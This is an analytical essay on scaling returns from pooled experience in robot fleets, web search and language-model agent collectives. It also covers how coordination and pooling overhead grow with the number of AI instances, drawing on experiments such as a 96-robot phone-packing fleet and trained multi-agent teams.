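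Robots that ran for the same amount of time did not contribute equally. In the 96-robot run, each robot completed between 45 and 222 of the 9,834 attempts. Some succeeded in most of their attempts, while others failed in most. The simple formula D = N·d does not account for these differences.

An exponent near 1 has some theoretical support, because the earlier model of a fleet that learns only from failures gives an exponent of exactly 1. But in that model experience can never make a robot worse, so the model can't account for the two smallest fleets, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

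### The last doubling on each task

The other four tasks had smaller fleets. Their results are less regular than those for phone packaging.

| Task | Last doubling of the fleet | Success before and after | Failures before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arranging | 8 to 16 | 99.2%, 99.2% | 1, 1 |
| T-shirt folding | 8 to 16 | 94.2%, 98.3% | 7, 2 |
| Phone charging | 8 to 16 | 95.0%, 97.5% | 6, 3 |
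| Stool assembly | 16 to 32 | 92.5%, 93.3% | 9, 8 |
| Phone packaging | 32 to 64 | 92.5%, 95.0% | 9, 6 |

Total failures across all tasks fell from 32 to 20, a drop of 38%, which is equivalent to an exponent of about 0.7. The improvement varied widely between tasks. Adding eight robots made no measurable difference to flower arranging, which already had almost no failures.

Stool assembly is the more worrying case. Going from 8 robots to 16 cut failures from 30 to 9, but the next 16 robots removed only one more failure. With so few failures, this could be bad luck. It could also mean that most of the remaining failures can't be eliminated with this robot and this way of training, in which case another 32 robots would help just as little. A fleet's owner can't tell which is true without running many more tests or looking closely at what goes wrong.

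### More robots can dilute human help

The results were much less encouraging in the stage where people corrected the robots, which the researchers ran separately with different fleet sizes. On stool assembly, success was 80.0% with both four and eight robots, then fell to 63.3% with sixteen, the same rate as after the demonstrations, before anyone corrected the model. On phone packaging, going from eight robots to sixteen raised success only from 65.0% to 67.5%, and on phone charging, going from four to eight made no difference. Success on the two easier tasks kept improving up to eight robots, the largest fleet the researchers tried on them at this stage.

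*Learning from Fleet Experience* offers the possible explanation that the operators could not properly watch and correct so many robots. If so, doubling the number of robots did not double the useful experience, because that depended on a person being ready to step in. A firm whose AI consultants learn mainly from human partners' comments could reach the same limit long before the consultants ran out of new situations.

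Human help is nevertheless very valuable per attempt. The researchers also trained a single robot from the same starting model, using frequent human corrections, a different learning method and only about 40 complete attempts at packing. It reached 85.0%, close to the 86.7% of the 16-robot fleet that worked without corrections. The fleet needed 32 robots to do clearly better. On stool assembly, however, the single robot did no better than the starting model.

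### Choosing what to train on

The researchers also tested how much the choice of recordings matters. They trained a 16-robot fleet on phone packaging using all the successful recordings equally, instead of using failures to select among them. The success rate fell from 86.7% with selection to 64.2% without it, well below the model's starting rate of 79.2%. Judging by the curve for different fleet sizes, about six robots would have achieved 64.2% with selection.

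This selection is milder than the data pruning discussed earlier. Ordinary successes stay in the pool and the model still trains on some of them, which may be why the method avoids the distortion of keeping only unusual cases.

Smaller details also affected success. When the system did not extend the matching recordings by a second on each side, success was 57.5%. Sending out a new version of the model every 100 training updates, instead of every 500, gave 75.0%, and sending one every 1,500 gave 80.0%. Dropping the extension reduced success more than halving the fleet to eight robots would have, while the other two changes had smaller effects. The group ran these comparisons only with 16 robots on phone packaging. The best settings may be different for 4 robots or 96, so the curve may partly reflect how well one set of choices suits each fleet size.

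### Two other fleets

An earlier study, *SOP* (2026), also used AgiBot's robots but varied fleet size over a much smaller range. In its system, robots work, people take over when needed, and a central computer retrains the shared model and sends it back within seconds or tens of seconds. In one experiment, fleets of one, two and four robots trained for three hours to restock shop shelves and reached success rates of 80.5%, 88.7% and 92.5%. The first doubling of fleet size removed 42% of the failures and the second removed 34% of the rest, which gives an overall exponent of about 0.7.

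All three fleets trained on the same four graphics processors, so extra computing power can't explain the improvement. That makes this small experiment a useful check on the larger one. The small experiment's exponent is slightly below the 0.8 for phone packaging, but the tasks and learning methods also differ.

*SOP* also reports how long each fleet took to reach 80% success: 174 minutes with one robot, 127 with two and 72 with four. The paper describes this as near-linear scaling, but four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one and used 65% more robot time in total (287 minutes instead of 174). Some of the difference may come from training time that extra robots don't shorten. The paper leaves open whether the pattern continues in much larger fleets.

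A few months later, *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built on the same system, using 16 robots. It describes a "data flywheel" in which deploying more robots improves the shared model, which in turn improves later deployments. But its main experiments keep the fleet at 16, so they can't show how much each additional robot improves the model.

The study shows that one model can learn from robots with different jobs. Four robots restocked shelves, three made cocktails, three brewed tea, three made fruit juice and three packed shoes. Together they gathered about 60 hours of experience in four hours, and the shared model reached an average score of 0.95 out of 1 over eight tasks. The comparison did not include a separate model for each job, so it is not clear whether experience from one job improved performance on another.

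It also shows how much results depend on the learning method. On the four long jobs, the model scored 0.91, while a model trained with the same four hours to imitate successful attempts and human corrections scored 0.73. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to learning from failures and partial successes as well. The first model fell 0.09 short of a perfect score, a third of the other model's shortfall. If the shortfall shrinks with experience at an exponent of 0.8, achieving the same reduction through experience alone would take a fleet nearly four times as large.

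### New robots or new surroundings

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), by Lin and colleagues, is often useful in arguments about fleets, although it did not vary the number of robots. The researchers varied the number of objects, environments and human demonstrations a robot model learned from, then measured how far its score on unfamiliar objects or in unfamiliar environments fell short of the maximum. The shortfall followed an approximate power law in the number of training objects, environments, and object-environment pairs. When the objects and environments stayed the same, the researchers found no clear power law in the number of demonstrations.

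On this evidence, a second robot in the same room with the same objects adds much less than one in a new room. The exponents for objects and environments ranged from 0.45 to 0.84, so each doubling of variety removed between 27% and 44% of the shortfall. Lin and colleagues left out the floor for irreducible error because they thought six data points were too few to justify fitting it. As in the language studies, leaving it out can make an exponent too low.

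The 96 robots packing phones learned a great deal from each other even though they all worked at one site, on one task. But the test was equally narrow, measuring only whether the model could pack the same kind of phone on two robots it had not trained on. Robots of the same design differ slightly in their hardware and calibration, and each has its own workstation, so for that test every added robot was a slightly new environment. A firm that wanted its robots to pack other products in other factories would have to measure success there, and the model might learn little about that work from 96 robots at one site.

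### Why robots seem to learn faster than language models

In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) reviewed 327 papers on robots that use large models and found scaling results in only 13% of them. They fitted a power law with a floor to each set of results. Across the 131 fits that concerned the amount of data, the mean exponent was 0.276 and the median was 0.217.

They conclude that robots improve notably faster with scale than language models do. For language, they use the exponents of Kaplan and colleagues, whose formula has no floor, and they give the exponent for data as 0.076 although the original figure is 0.095. The exponent of 0.28 from Hoffmann and colleagues is a fairer comparison because their formula has a floor, as the one for robots does, and it is almost exactly the robot average. The 24 results from physical robots average higher, at 0.357, but this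 is still no higher than the corrected figure of 0.37 for language.

So robots in general may not learn faster. The broad collections of demonstrations in the first section gave an exponent of only about 0.1. The high values come from the fleets and from experiments that deliberately increased variety.

The fleets were tested on narrow tasks. A phone-packing robot handles the same few objects all day, while a language model has to predict text on every subject. In Hutter's model, a job with a short tail has an exponent close to 1, because a learner soon runs out of unfamiliar situations. Sartor and Thompson also find a higher exponent for familiar tasks, with an average of 0.389 for tasks that appeared in the training data and 0.155 for tasks that did not. Doubling the data removed about 24% of the reducible error on the familiar tasks and only 10% on the unfamiliar ones. Patel's consultants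 would keep meeting new kinds of client, so the lower exponent probably fits them better.

Fleets also collect more relevant data, because each robot records the situations that the current model's actions lead to. In *SOP*, another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised the success rate at restocking shelves from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of live practice with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Internet text is more like the demonstrations, because nobody wrote it in response to a model's mistakes.

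Language researchers also usually score their models by loss, while robotics researchers count completed tasks. Hestness and colleagues found that the scoring method changes the exponent for images. It also changes the exponent for phone packaging, which has ten steps. If every step were equally likely to fail, independently of the others, the exponent between 4 and 64 robots would be about 0.9 for errors per step instead of 0.8 for failed boxes. Sartor and Thompson suggest that the heavy use of images and video in robotics may matter too, because their robot exponents resemble those for image models.

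Their averages are rough. They accepted any set of results with at least three data points, but a power law with a floor has three adjustable numbers and can usually fit three points exactly, whether or not the law is right. In the typical study, the largest dataset was only ten times the size of the smallest. They also restricted the analysis to exponents between 0 and 1, which covered 87% of the cases. This would have excluded results like the 1.1 for phone packaging, as well as cases in which more data made a robot worse.

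Many robotics studies also test models in conditions that overlap with the training data, which tends to inflate their results. The best success rate in each set of results averaged only 67%. These studies therefore provide little evidence about success rates above 95%, where the larger phone-packing fleets operated and each additional robot added about a tenth of a percentage point.

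## What pooled experience has bought in software

Online services pool records from far more contributors than any robot fleet does. But a company can't easily rerun a search engine with half its users, so most of the evidence about the effect of adding a contributor comes from records the company already had.

### Amazon's sales forecasts

A retailer can get more data for its sales forecasts by following each product for longer or by pooling the records of more products. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used Amazon's own sales data to separate the two. In theory, the relative error of a forecast should shrink at the rate

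1/√N + 1/√T

where N is the number of products and T is the number of periods for which a product has been on sale. Each term has an exponent of 0.5, so doubling N should remove 29% of the first term and none of the second.

Amazon's forecasts improved as products' sales histories grew longer, but hardly changed as the number of products grew. A new product's sales history helped Amazon forecast sales of that product but did little for the others. Patel expects something similar of consultants, because what they know about one client is often useless to another.

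The flat result doesn't prove that data on one product is useless for forecasting another. In a pool that is already large, the benefit of more products could be too small to detect. For example, if the two terms have equal weight and the pool covers 10,000 products and 100 weeks of sales, doubling the number of products would cut the error by less than 3%, while doubling the number of weeks would cut it by 27%. The result also depends on how Amazon made its forecasts at the time, and another method might have carried more over from one product to another.

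### Web search

Lessons should transfer more easily in web search, because many people type the same words. If users keep skipping the first result and clicking the fourth, the search engine can move the fourth result up for everyone who types those words later. Antitrust authorities allege that such data helps protect Google's share of about 90% of the world market. Google replies that the returns to more data are modest.

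Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated the returns to pooled experience from the internal logs of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They sampled 43,991 search terms for which Bing had no record in the year to January 2022, then followed each term for another year. They measured quality by the share of searches in which the user clicked the top result. People who look up a news event early may be more eager to click than those who look it up later, so the researchers counted only changes in clicking that they could attribute to a change in the top result.

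The click rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of earlier searches for the same term. On the fitted curve, going from 10 searches to 20 adds about 0.45 percentage points, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds about 0.58. Each of the extra thousand searches therefore helps a later user about 1/80 as much as each of the extra ten. But the more popular term has a hundred times as many users, so the total benefit per search is about the same.

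If users and overhead both grow in proportion to the pool, such a curve has no break-even size, because the ratio of gain to overhead is the same at every doubling. The click rate can't exceed 100%, so the rise must eventually stop, but the curve fits well from the first search to about the ten-thousandth.

#### What Google's data would do for Bing

Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. In the US desktop market they study, Google has about eight times Bing's share. If its data is also eight times as large, and every search without a click on the top result counts as an error, the exponent is below 0.01. But more data probably couldn't fix most of those errors. If the highest attainable click rate were 30%, the same gain would give an exponent of about 0.11. Without knowing the irreducible error, nobody can compare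 the exponent for search with those for language models or robots.

Bing would also gain very few users from the extra quality. In the researchers' simulation, sharing Google's data leaves both market shares unchanged to the nearest tenth of a percentage point and is worth about one cent per user per year. By contrast, Bing's share rises from 11% to 24% if users are attentive, can switch without effort and know how good both search engines are.

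Part of the reason is that users respond weakly to quality. In a field experiment with 2,354 people, the researchers paid some Google users to try Bing and secretly reversed the order of its results for some of them. The reversal lowered Bing's market share by 3.4 percentage points (standard error 2.9). In the earlier calculation of a leader's advantage, a lead in experience grows only if clients respond strongly enough to fewer errors. These users probably don't respond that strongly, although the experiment can't rule out a drop of up to nine points.

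The researchers call their estimate of the returns to data more speculative than the rest of the study. It comes entirely from new search terms, which rarely become as popular as the terms that bring in much of the traffic. The main version also assumes that Bing learns nothing about one term from searches for another, although a version without this assumption gives similar results. But more than 38.7% of searches on Bing were for terms that people entered fewer than 100 times in a year, and for these terms a few more searches make a noticeable difference.

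A coding assistant that retrains on its users' choices, such as Cursor Tab, is closer to Patel's consultants than a search engine is. But its daily request count measures only how much data its users supply. To find out what the last hundred million requests contribute, the company would have to compare otherwise identical versions trained on feedback from different numbers of users.

### Agents that read each other's reports

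Language-model agents can also share experience without retraining, by writing down what they learn for other agents to read. Schmidgall and Moor (2025) tried this in *AgentRxiv* with automated research laboratories, each a group of agents that reviews earlier work, runs experiments and writes a report. Each laboratory uploads its report to a shared server, where others can find it when they search for related work. The laboratories' task was to find better ways of prompting a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 test.

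A single laboratory wrote 40 reports, consulting five of its own earlier reports and five outside papers for each one. Its best technique raised the model's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%, a relative improvement of 11.4%. Three laboratories working in parallel and sharing their reports achieved a relative improvement of 13.7%, to about 79.8% accuracy. With the two extra laboratories, the model solved about eight more problems out of 500, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

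Schmidgall and Moor say that agents with access to earlier reports improve more than agents working in isolation. But both percentages compare the new techniques with the model's original accuracy, so they include any gains a laboratory would have made alone. Three laboratories also try more techniques than one, so their best result will tend to be higher even if they share nothing. A fairer test of sharing would compare three laboratories that have access to the server with three that don't.

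The parallel laboratories made their discoveries sooner but used more computing power to make them. Some of the extra computation probably went to duplicated work, since two laboratories can pursue the same idea before either has published it. The best technique from the single laboratory also improved results by an average of 3.3% on other tests and with four other models, and a copy that had never attempted MATH-500 could use it.

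### Shared memories

*Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), by Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues at the memory-chip maker Kioxia, reports what looks like perfect pooling. Their agents answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article. After each question, an agent could save a successful attempt and any general rules it had drawn, then consult what it had saved before answering the next. Ten agents with a shared memory reached a success rate of 0.62 after 50 questions each, or 500 in total. A single agent also needed 500 questions to reach that rate.

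Ten instances appeared to learn exactly as much as one instance with ten times the experience, as the formula D = N·d assumes, but the experiment's design made this result likely. The 500 questions were the same 50 in ten different orders, so remembering earlier answers would help a great deal. The researchers also plotted the success rate of the last agent in each round, which could already read what the other nine had just saved. The single agent worked through the same questions in a matching order. The two arrangements were therefore nearly the same process, except that ten agents took turns in one of them.

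The experiment shows that little is lost when identical agents exchange written notes. In a real collective, though, a thousand consultants work at once for different clients, and each finishes a job before seeing what the others learned. The study compares only one agent with ten, so it can't show whether the tenth contributed less than the second.

*EpiCon* (2026) tests whether experience is useful to a system other than the one that gathered it. It gave agents a fixed bank of memories and one attempt at each problem. Across eleven benchmarks, the bank raised scores by an average of 3.2 percentage points when it came from a system with a different underlying model. The gain was 4.2 points when the bank came from a system with a different harness, the software that supplies a model with its tools and instructions. When a second system added to the bank, the first sometimes benefited, depending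 on the task and on which system had made the additions. The choice of contributor evidently matters even in a collective too small for overlapping experience to be a concern.

Few experiments with language-model agents vary the number of contributors, and those that do don't isolate the effect of pooling. In *EMR* (2026), a group of agents answers medical exam questions and saves lessons from its reasoning to a library. Accuracy rises as the group grows from small to moderate size and then levels off, while the library gets much larger. But the agents also discuss each question, and a bigger group brings more opinions, so some of the early gain would probably have appeared without the library.

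*TRACE* (2026) uses teams of 4, 8, 16 and 32 agents, a range closer to that of the robot fleets, but it measures whether an agent returning after an absence can tell which of its memories are out of date. Accuracy stayed between 95.9% and 96.2% at every team size, which is some evidence that a check for outdated memories keeps working as a team grows. The check also seems necessary, since the returning agent rejected out-of-date information 99% of the time with it and only 44% without it. A firm whose consultants shared notes about tax rules would need a similar check every time the rules changed.

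None of this work is comparable to the phone-packing experiment with 4 to 96 robots. An equivalent experiment would use collectives of ten, a hundred and a thousand language-model agents, give each copy the same number of different jobs, pool the notes, and test the result on new jobs.

How agents write the notes also affects what a larger pool costs. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) shares experience between the users of an agent in two stages. The agent condenses each user's sessions into a few lessons, then passes them to the shared memory, which can revise old entries as well as add new ones. Compared with sending the raw sessions, this made the pool smaller and cheaper to build, and the agents that used it performed better. The study doesn't isolate the benefit of other users' experience, because its full system adds the user's own past lessons and the shared ones at the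 same time.

### One agent working for longer

The largest body of data on how agents learn from experience comes from *EdgeBench*, which varies the time agents have rather than the number of agents. It gave five leading models at least 12 hours on each task, with three runs per task. The average scores follow an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time, called a *log-sigmoid*. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the scores for the rest of the 12 hours to within one point out of 100.

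ByteDance's researchers explain the shape by treating a task as a network of small achievements, where each one makes its neighbours easier to reach. If x is the share of the attainable score that the agent has reached, then

dx / d(log t) = k·x·(1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains to achieve. Progress depends on the logarithm of time because, in this theory, each step up in difficulty multiplies the number of possibilities the agent has to search.

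If k is 1 and the agent has reached 10% of its ceiling, the next six doublings of time add about 8, 13, 16, 17, 14 and 10 percentage points. A power law with an exponent of 0.28, also starting at 10%, would add 16, 13, 11, 9, 7 and 6. Someone who measured only the first few doublings of an S-shaped curve would greatly overestimate the gains from later ones.

By the time the published scores begin, most of the models seem to be past the steepest part.

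| Model | Score after 2 hours | Points added from 2 to 4 hours | Points added from 4 to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The data provide little evidence about very late doublings. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well as the log-sigmoid, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39. Two of them approach the ceiling faster than any power law, so under those curves the later doublings add much less.

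Because each agent worked alone, the curve doesn't show what happens when the number of agents doubles. A collective might follow a similar curve if one instance's lessons made it easier for others to learn more, as a research discovery can. In Hutter's model, by contrast, instances learn each situation separately, and returns diminish from the start.

One of the experiments gives a rough idea of what sharing could add. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 17 tasks for 12 hours without a break and scored 43.0. The best of six two-hour attempts, with nothing carried over between them, scored 36.1. Six instances working for two hours each without sharing would be equivalent to those separate attempts. If they shared everything, they might close some of the 6.9-point gap, but probably not all of it, because instances working at the same time can't build on each other's finished work.

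In one recorded run, an agent reconstructing a published analysis of gravitational waves submitted 224 versions in 12 hours. Only 27 of them improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. A firm that pooled just those 27 would handle about an eighth of the records, but it would lose the failures, which the agent had repeatedly used to decide where to look next.

#### Fewer models keep improving

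The smooth average also hides how uneven the later gains are. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed results from *EdgeBench* and from AutoLab, another set of long research and engineering tasks. It covered 71 tasks in ten categories, with four or five models in each category. The average score rose from 38.3 at the end of the first recorded interval to 44.9 at the end of the last, but the share of models that improved on a given task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last.

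Much of that fall may come from how the researchers divided the time. The *EdgeBench* intervals are two hours long, so the first, from two hours to four, doubles the elapsed time, while the last, from ten to twelve, adds only a fifth. AutoLab's intervals also shrink relative to elapsed time. If a model had the same chance of improving in every doubling of time, the share would still drop from 83% to around 40%, slightly below the 48% that Zheng and colleagues observed. Their result is consistent with ordinary diminishing returns to time, even if the agents still had things to learn.

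Zheng and colleagues designed a rule that stops a run when its progress so far suggests that further gains won't justify the computing cost. On recorded data, the rule cut running time by about a third and lowered scores by 2.4% on AutoLab and 3.3% on *EdgeBench*. The owner of a large collective could use a similar rule to decide which instances should keep practising, but it would first need testing on copies of one model, because the study compared different models that each worked alone.

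## How overhead grows with the number of instances

Whether doubling the number of instances again is worthwhile depends on how fast overhead grows as well as on how fast error falls. Teamwork overhead and pooling overhead are different, though people often use evidence about one to argue about the other. Knowing that a team of agents wastes half its time on messages doesn't help us estimate the overhead of sending finished records to a central trainer. The 96 robots that packed phones each had their own table and never had to coordinate with one another, whereas in most experiments with teams, the agents work on a single problem and keep nothing they learned from it.

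### One upload per job

With a central trainer, each instance needs only one connection, however many instances there are. Doubling the collective doubles the records to send, check and train on, so the overhead grows in proportion to the number of instances.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, each robot finished an attempt about every four minutes and sent the recording, typically 1.58 gigabytes, to the cloud once. The 96 robots together completed 24 attempts a minute, so uploads used about 5 gigabits a second, a sixth of what the link could carry. At that rate about 570 robots would fill the link, not counting the camera images they also send while working. The owner would need a second link, but the cost per robot would stay roughly the same. If every robot had instead sent its recordings to the other 95, the traffic would have been about 480 gigabits a second, and doubling the fleet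 would have quadrupled it.

Sending the results back adds even less overhead. The model runs on cloud servers rather than on the robots, so a new version has to reach only those servers. They send each robot its next movements, which takes less than two kilobytes a second. A firm that ran its AI consultants in its own data centres could update them in the same way.

The work of searching for stored successes that resemble each failure can grow faster than the fleet. If robots keep failing at the same rate and the store grows in proportion to the fleet, doubling the fleet doubles both the failures and the stored successes, so the number of comparisons quadruples. The researchers reduce this work by storing only recent successes and skipping two of every three frames, which made the search about six times faster.

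### Faults and restarts

A larger fleet also breaks down more often. During the run with 96 robots, a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average. The causes included lost network connections, flat batteries and faulty joints. In one case, a computer ran out of memory and stopped four robots within two minutes. Even so, restarting only the affected robots kept the loss to 8.3 of about 660 robot-hours, the 1.3% mentioned earlier. In the ten minutes after a typical fault, the fleet completed 99% as many attempts as in the ten minutes before it.

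Suppose each robot causes λ faults an hour and each fault stops one robot for t hours. A fleet of N robots then loses N·λ·t robot-hours every hour, or a fraction λ·t of its total time. Doubling the fleet doubles both the lost time and the total time, so the fraction stays the same.

If every fault stopped the whole fleet, the share of time lost would be

1 − 1/(1 + N·λ·t)

The researchers measured λ at 0.0288. With a two-minute restart, 96 robots would lose 8.4% of their time and 192 would lose 15.6%. While the loss is small, doubling the fleet nearly doubles it, but the growth slows later because the loss can't exceed 100%. With a ten-minute restart, 1,024 robots would lose 83%, and a fleet of any size would collect no more experience than about 208 uninterrupted robots, because 1/(λ·t) is about 208.

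The prediction that the 1.3% will stay the same as the fleet grows assumes that robots will not fail more often or take longer to repair. It also leaves out failures of the cloud servers or the link, which would stop every robot at once.

Waiting can slow a fleet more than faults do. The researchers replayed the run's records as if every robot had to finish an attempt before the model could be updated. The fleet would have collected only 33% as many attempts, since each round would have lasted as long as the slowest robot took. Even with all unusually long pauses removed, it would have collected 78%. They didn't repeat this calculation for other fleet sizes, but the slowest of 200 robots will usually take longer than the slowest of 100. Overhead can stay proportional to the number of instances only if each one can send its lessons without waiting for the rest.

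### Labels and resets

The 1.3% doesn't include the time robots spent waiting for people. Outside the lunch break, an average of 65 of the 96 robots were working on an attempt at any moment. Faults accounted for only about one of the other 31. The rest were probably waiting much of the time for operators to label an attempt and reset the table.

A typical attempt lasted 3.2 minutes, and the next one began 0.9 minutes later. If each gap kept one person busy, 24 attempts a minute would require about 22 people, or one for every four or five robots. A fleet of 192 robots would need about 44. If the owner bought the extra robots but hired nobody, the 22 people could still reset only 24 tables a minute, and the second 96 robots would add almost no experience.

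Software that recognises success could take over some of this work. Researchers have used such detectors to let robots practise with little supervision, although someone may still have to reset the table between attempts. With AI consultants, someone has to judge whether the advice was good, which can take months. If a human partner reviews every case, the reviews could easily cost more than transmitting the records and training on them.

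### Two models of teamwork

Overhead is harder to keep low in teamwork, because one agent's work can depend on what several others are doing. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) compares two simple models of the time agents spend coordinating. In both models, a channel between two agents takes up a fraction c of each one's time.

If all n agents talk to each other, each has n − 1 channels and spends this share of its time coordinating:

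c·(n − 1)

In a reporting tree, where every agent except the top one has a single manager, there are only n − 1 channels in total. Each channel occupies two agents, so the average share is

2c·(n − 1)/n

The first share keeps growing until no time is left for work. The second never reaches 2c. With c at 5%, the two models give these results:

| Agents | All talk to all: share spent coordinating | Work done, in full-time agents | Tree: share spent coordinating | Work done, in full-time agents |
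|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 1.9 | 5% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 20% | 4.0 | 8% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 45% | 5.5 | 9% | 9.1 |
| 11 | 50% | 5.5 | 9.1% | 10.0 |
| 20 | 95% | 1.0 | 9.5% | 18.1 |
| 100 | over 100% | none | 9.9% | 90.1 |

When every agent talks to every other, the total time left for work peaks at 10 to 11 agents, and 20 agents get less done than two. In the tree, the share of time spent coordinating stays below 10% at any size. Total overhead therefore grows with the square of the number of agents when they all talk to each other, and roughly in proportion to the number of agents in the tree. In the earlier break-even model, this difference in growth separated a collective of seven from one of hundreds of thousands.

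The average overhead for the tree understates the load on managers. If c were 5%, an agent with 20 direct reports would spend all its time on them, so a large tree needs several layers. With ten reports per manager, a tree of 1,111 agents has three layers below the top, and a question may have to go up through all three and back down to reach another branch. Neither formula includes the resulting delay.

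### How a trained team spends its time

Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, also measured coordination in teams of AI agents. They trained a language model to run as an organisation, in which a "CEO" agent can hire up to eight specialists that all run the same model. The agents share files and a message board, and training rewards them all for the team's result. The measurements cover 12,852 runs on 21 long tasks, 15 in software and six in betting.

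Coordination took up 12% of working time when the CEO could hire one specialist, 27% with four and 30% with eight. The tree model fitted well with c at about 0.16, which implies a ceiling of 32%. The model in which all agents talk to each other fitted worse than a horizontal line.

But the agents weren't really organised as a tree. Specialists spent at most about 3% of their time dealing with the CEO at every team size. By the end of training, they spent about 6% on each other in teams of up to two specialists and 12% in teams with a limit of five to eight. Comparing runs within the same tasks, Zarov and colleagues found that coordination rose by 7.2 percentage points between a limit of four specialists and one of eight, whereas the fitted tree predicts a rise of about 3. On six tasks from outside training, coordination reached 34% with eight specialists, already slightly above the ceiling.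 The tree may describe small teams well, but the share of time spent on coordination may not level off in larger ones.

These figures also depend on what counts as coordination. Reading and writing shared documents is included, and without it the average share per agent falls from 21% to 12.5% and the tree has less of an advantage over the other model. Time spent waiting for messages is not counted, so the actual overhead of teamwork is higher. And because the CEO chose how many specialists to hire, harder tasks may have led to both larger teams and more coordination.

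#### What the lost time costs

When coordination rises from 12% to 30%, the time left for work falls from 88% to 70%. To produce as much per agent as before, each agent has to get more done in every remaining hour:

0.88 / 0.70 ≈ 1.26

Nine agents that each spend 70% of their time working do the work of 6.3 full-time agents, compared with 1.8 for two agents at 88%. To match the pair's output per agent, each of the nine would have to get about 26% more done in its working time. Specialisation might make that possible, since an agent that only tests code doesn't have to keep the whole design in view.

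Code output grew much more slowly than working time. A team's lines of code grew as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so doubling the specialists added 33% and going from one to eight multiplied output by 2.3. Coordination can't explain most of that shortfall, because it reduced each agent's working time by only a fifth.

Zarov and colleagues offer two other explanations. First, many of the tasks had a fixed goal, such as rewriting a software library to a given specification, which takes roughly the same amount of code however many agents write it. Output grew with an exponent of 0.31 on these tasks, compared with 0.66 on tasks where many approaches could work. Second, the count of specialists leaves out the CEO. If output were exactly proportional to the size of the whole team, this omission alone would lower the exponent from 1 to about 0.73. They also warn that lines of code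 don't measure how much of a team's output was useful, and that eight specialists are too few to establish a scaling law.

Some kinds of communication grew much faster than the team. The amount of text in shared channels grew with an exponent of 1.55, and agents' reading of each other's working notes grew with an exponent of 1.87. If channel text kept growing at that rate from 8 specialists to 800, there would be nearly 13 times as much per specialist. Agents can mute a channel or receive only short previews, so a large team might prevent this by reading selectively.

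#### What teamwork buys

Teams that spent almost no time coordinating scored below average, as did teams that spent more than 40% of their time on it. Teams with two to four specialists did best when they spent 5% to 15% of their time coordinating, and teams with five to eight did best at 15% to 20%. The differences were small, and teams that coordinated heavily may have had harder problems.

With eight specialists available, the trained model beat its own single-agent version on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 percentage points higher across all 16. A single agent allowed to write as much text as the whole team recovered about four-fifths of that gain, so much of it came from extra computation. But the researchers calculated that the team reached a similar score in about a third of the time. The team might therefore be worth using when a task is urgent, though a single agent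 given more time could produce work of almost the same quality.

### Studies that found heavier overheads

Other experiments are less favourable to teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams whose agents worked separately and combined their answers at the end had 58% overhead compared with a single agent. The overhead was 263% when agents debated each other, 285% when they reported to a central coordinator and 515% when they did both.

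An overhead of 515% means using about six times the resources of a single agent. The teams had at most four agents, so resource use in that structure grew faster than the number of agents. The other three structures used less than four times the resources of a single agent. The comparison is mainly between structures and covers few team sizes, so it can't show how much overhead any one structure would have with 40 or 400 agents.

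The effect on results depended on the task. In financial analysis, a central coordinator raised the average score by about 81%, from 0.349 to 0.631. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. The average change across all tasks and team structures was close to zero. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

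Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested up to eight copies of one model that spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation so far. The amount of text the models processed grew with the square of the team size. Over three rounds, four agents write 12 messages and read earlier messages 66 times in total, while eight agents write 24 and read earlier messages 276 times.

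With larger models, accuracy rose at first and then fell as agents joined, while teams of smaller models did not consistently do better than one agent. To check whether long conversations were the cause, Li and colleagues padded all of them to the same length. On abstract algebra, accuracy still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. But each team answered the same 17 questions three times, so the rise was six more correct answers out of 51 and the fall was four fewer. The quadratic growth in text follows directly from the design, so it is much more certain than the best team size.

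#### When all agents answer the same question

Agents can also waste effort by thinking alike. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), up to 30 agents answered the same question and then revised their answers after seeing each other's. If r is the correlation between any two agents' answers, N agents provide as much independent evidence as

N / (1 + (N − 1)·r)

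agents would if their answers were unrelated. If r stays constant as the team grows, this number can never exceed 1/r. On difficult multiple-choice questions r was about 0.85, so even an unlimited number of debating agents would be worth about 1.2 independent ones. On arithmetic problems the limit was about 1.8.

When 30 agents reconsidered their own answers to the arithmetic problems without seeing anyone else's, they produced about as much variety as six independent agents. They still tended to be right or wrong together, so much of that variety was in their wrong answers. Their accuracy was within three percentage points of the accuracy of debate, which suggests that most of the benefit came from reconsidering. Of the remedies that Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing different models raised the limit, which a collective of identical copies can't do.

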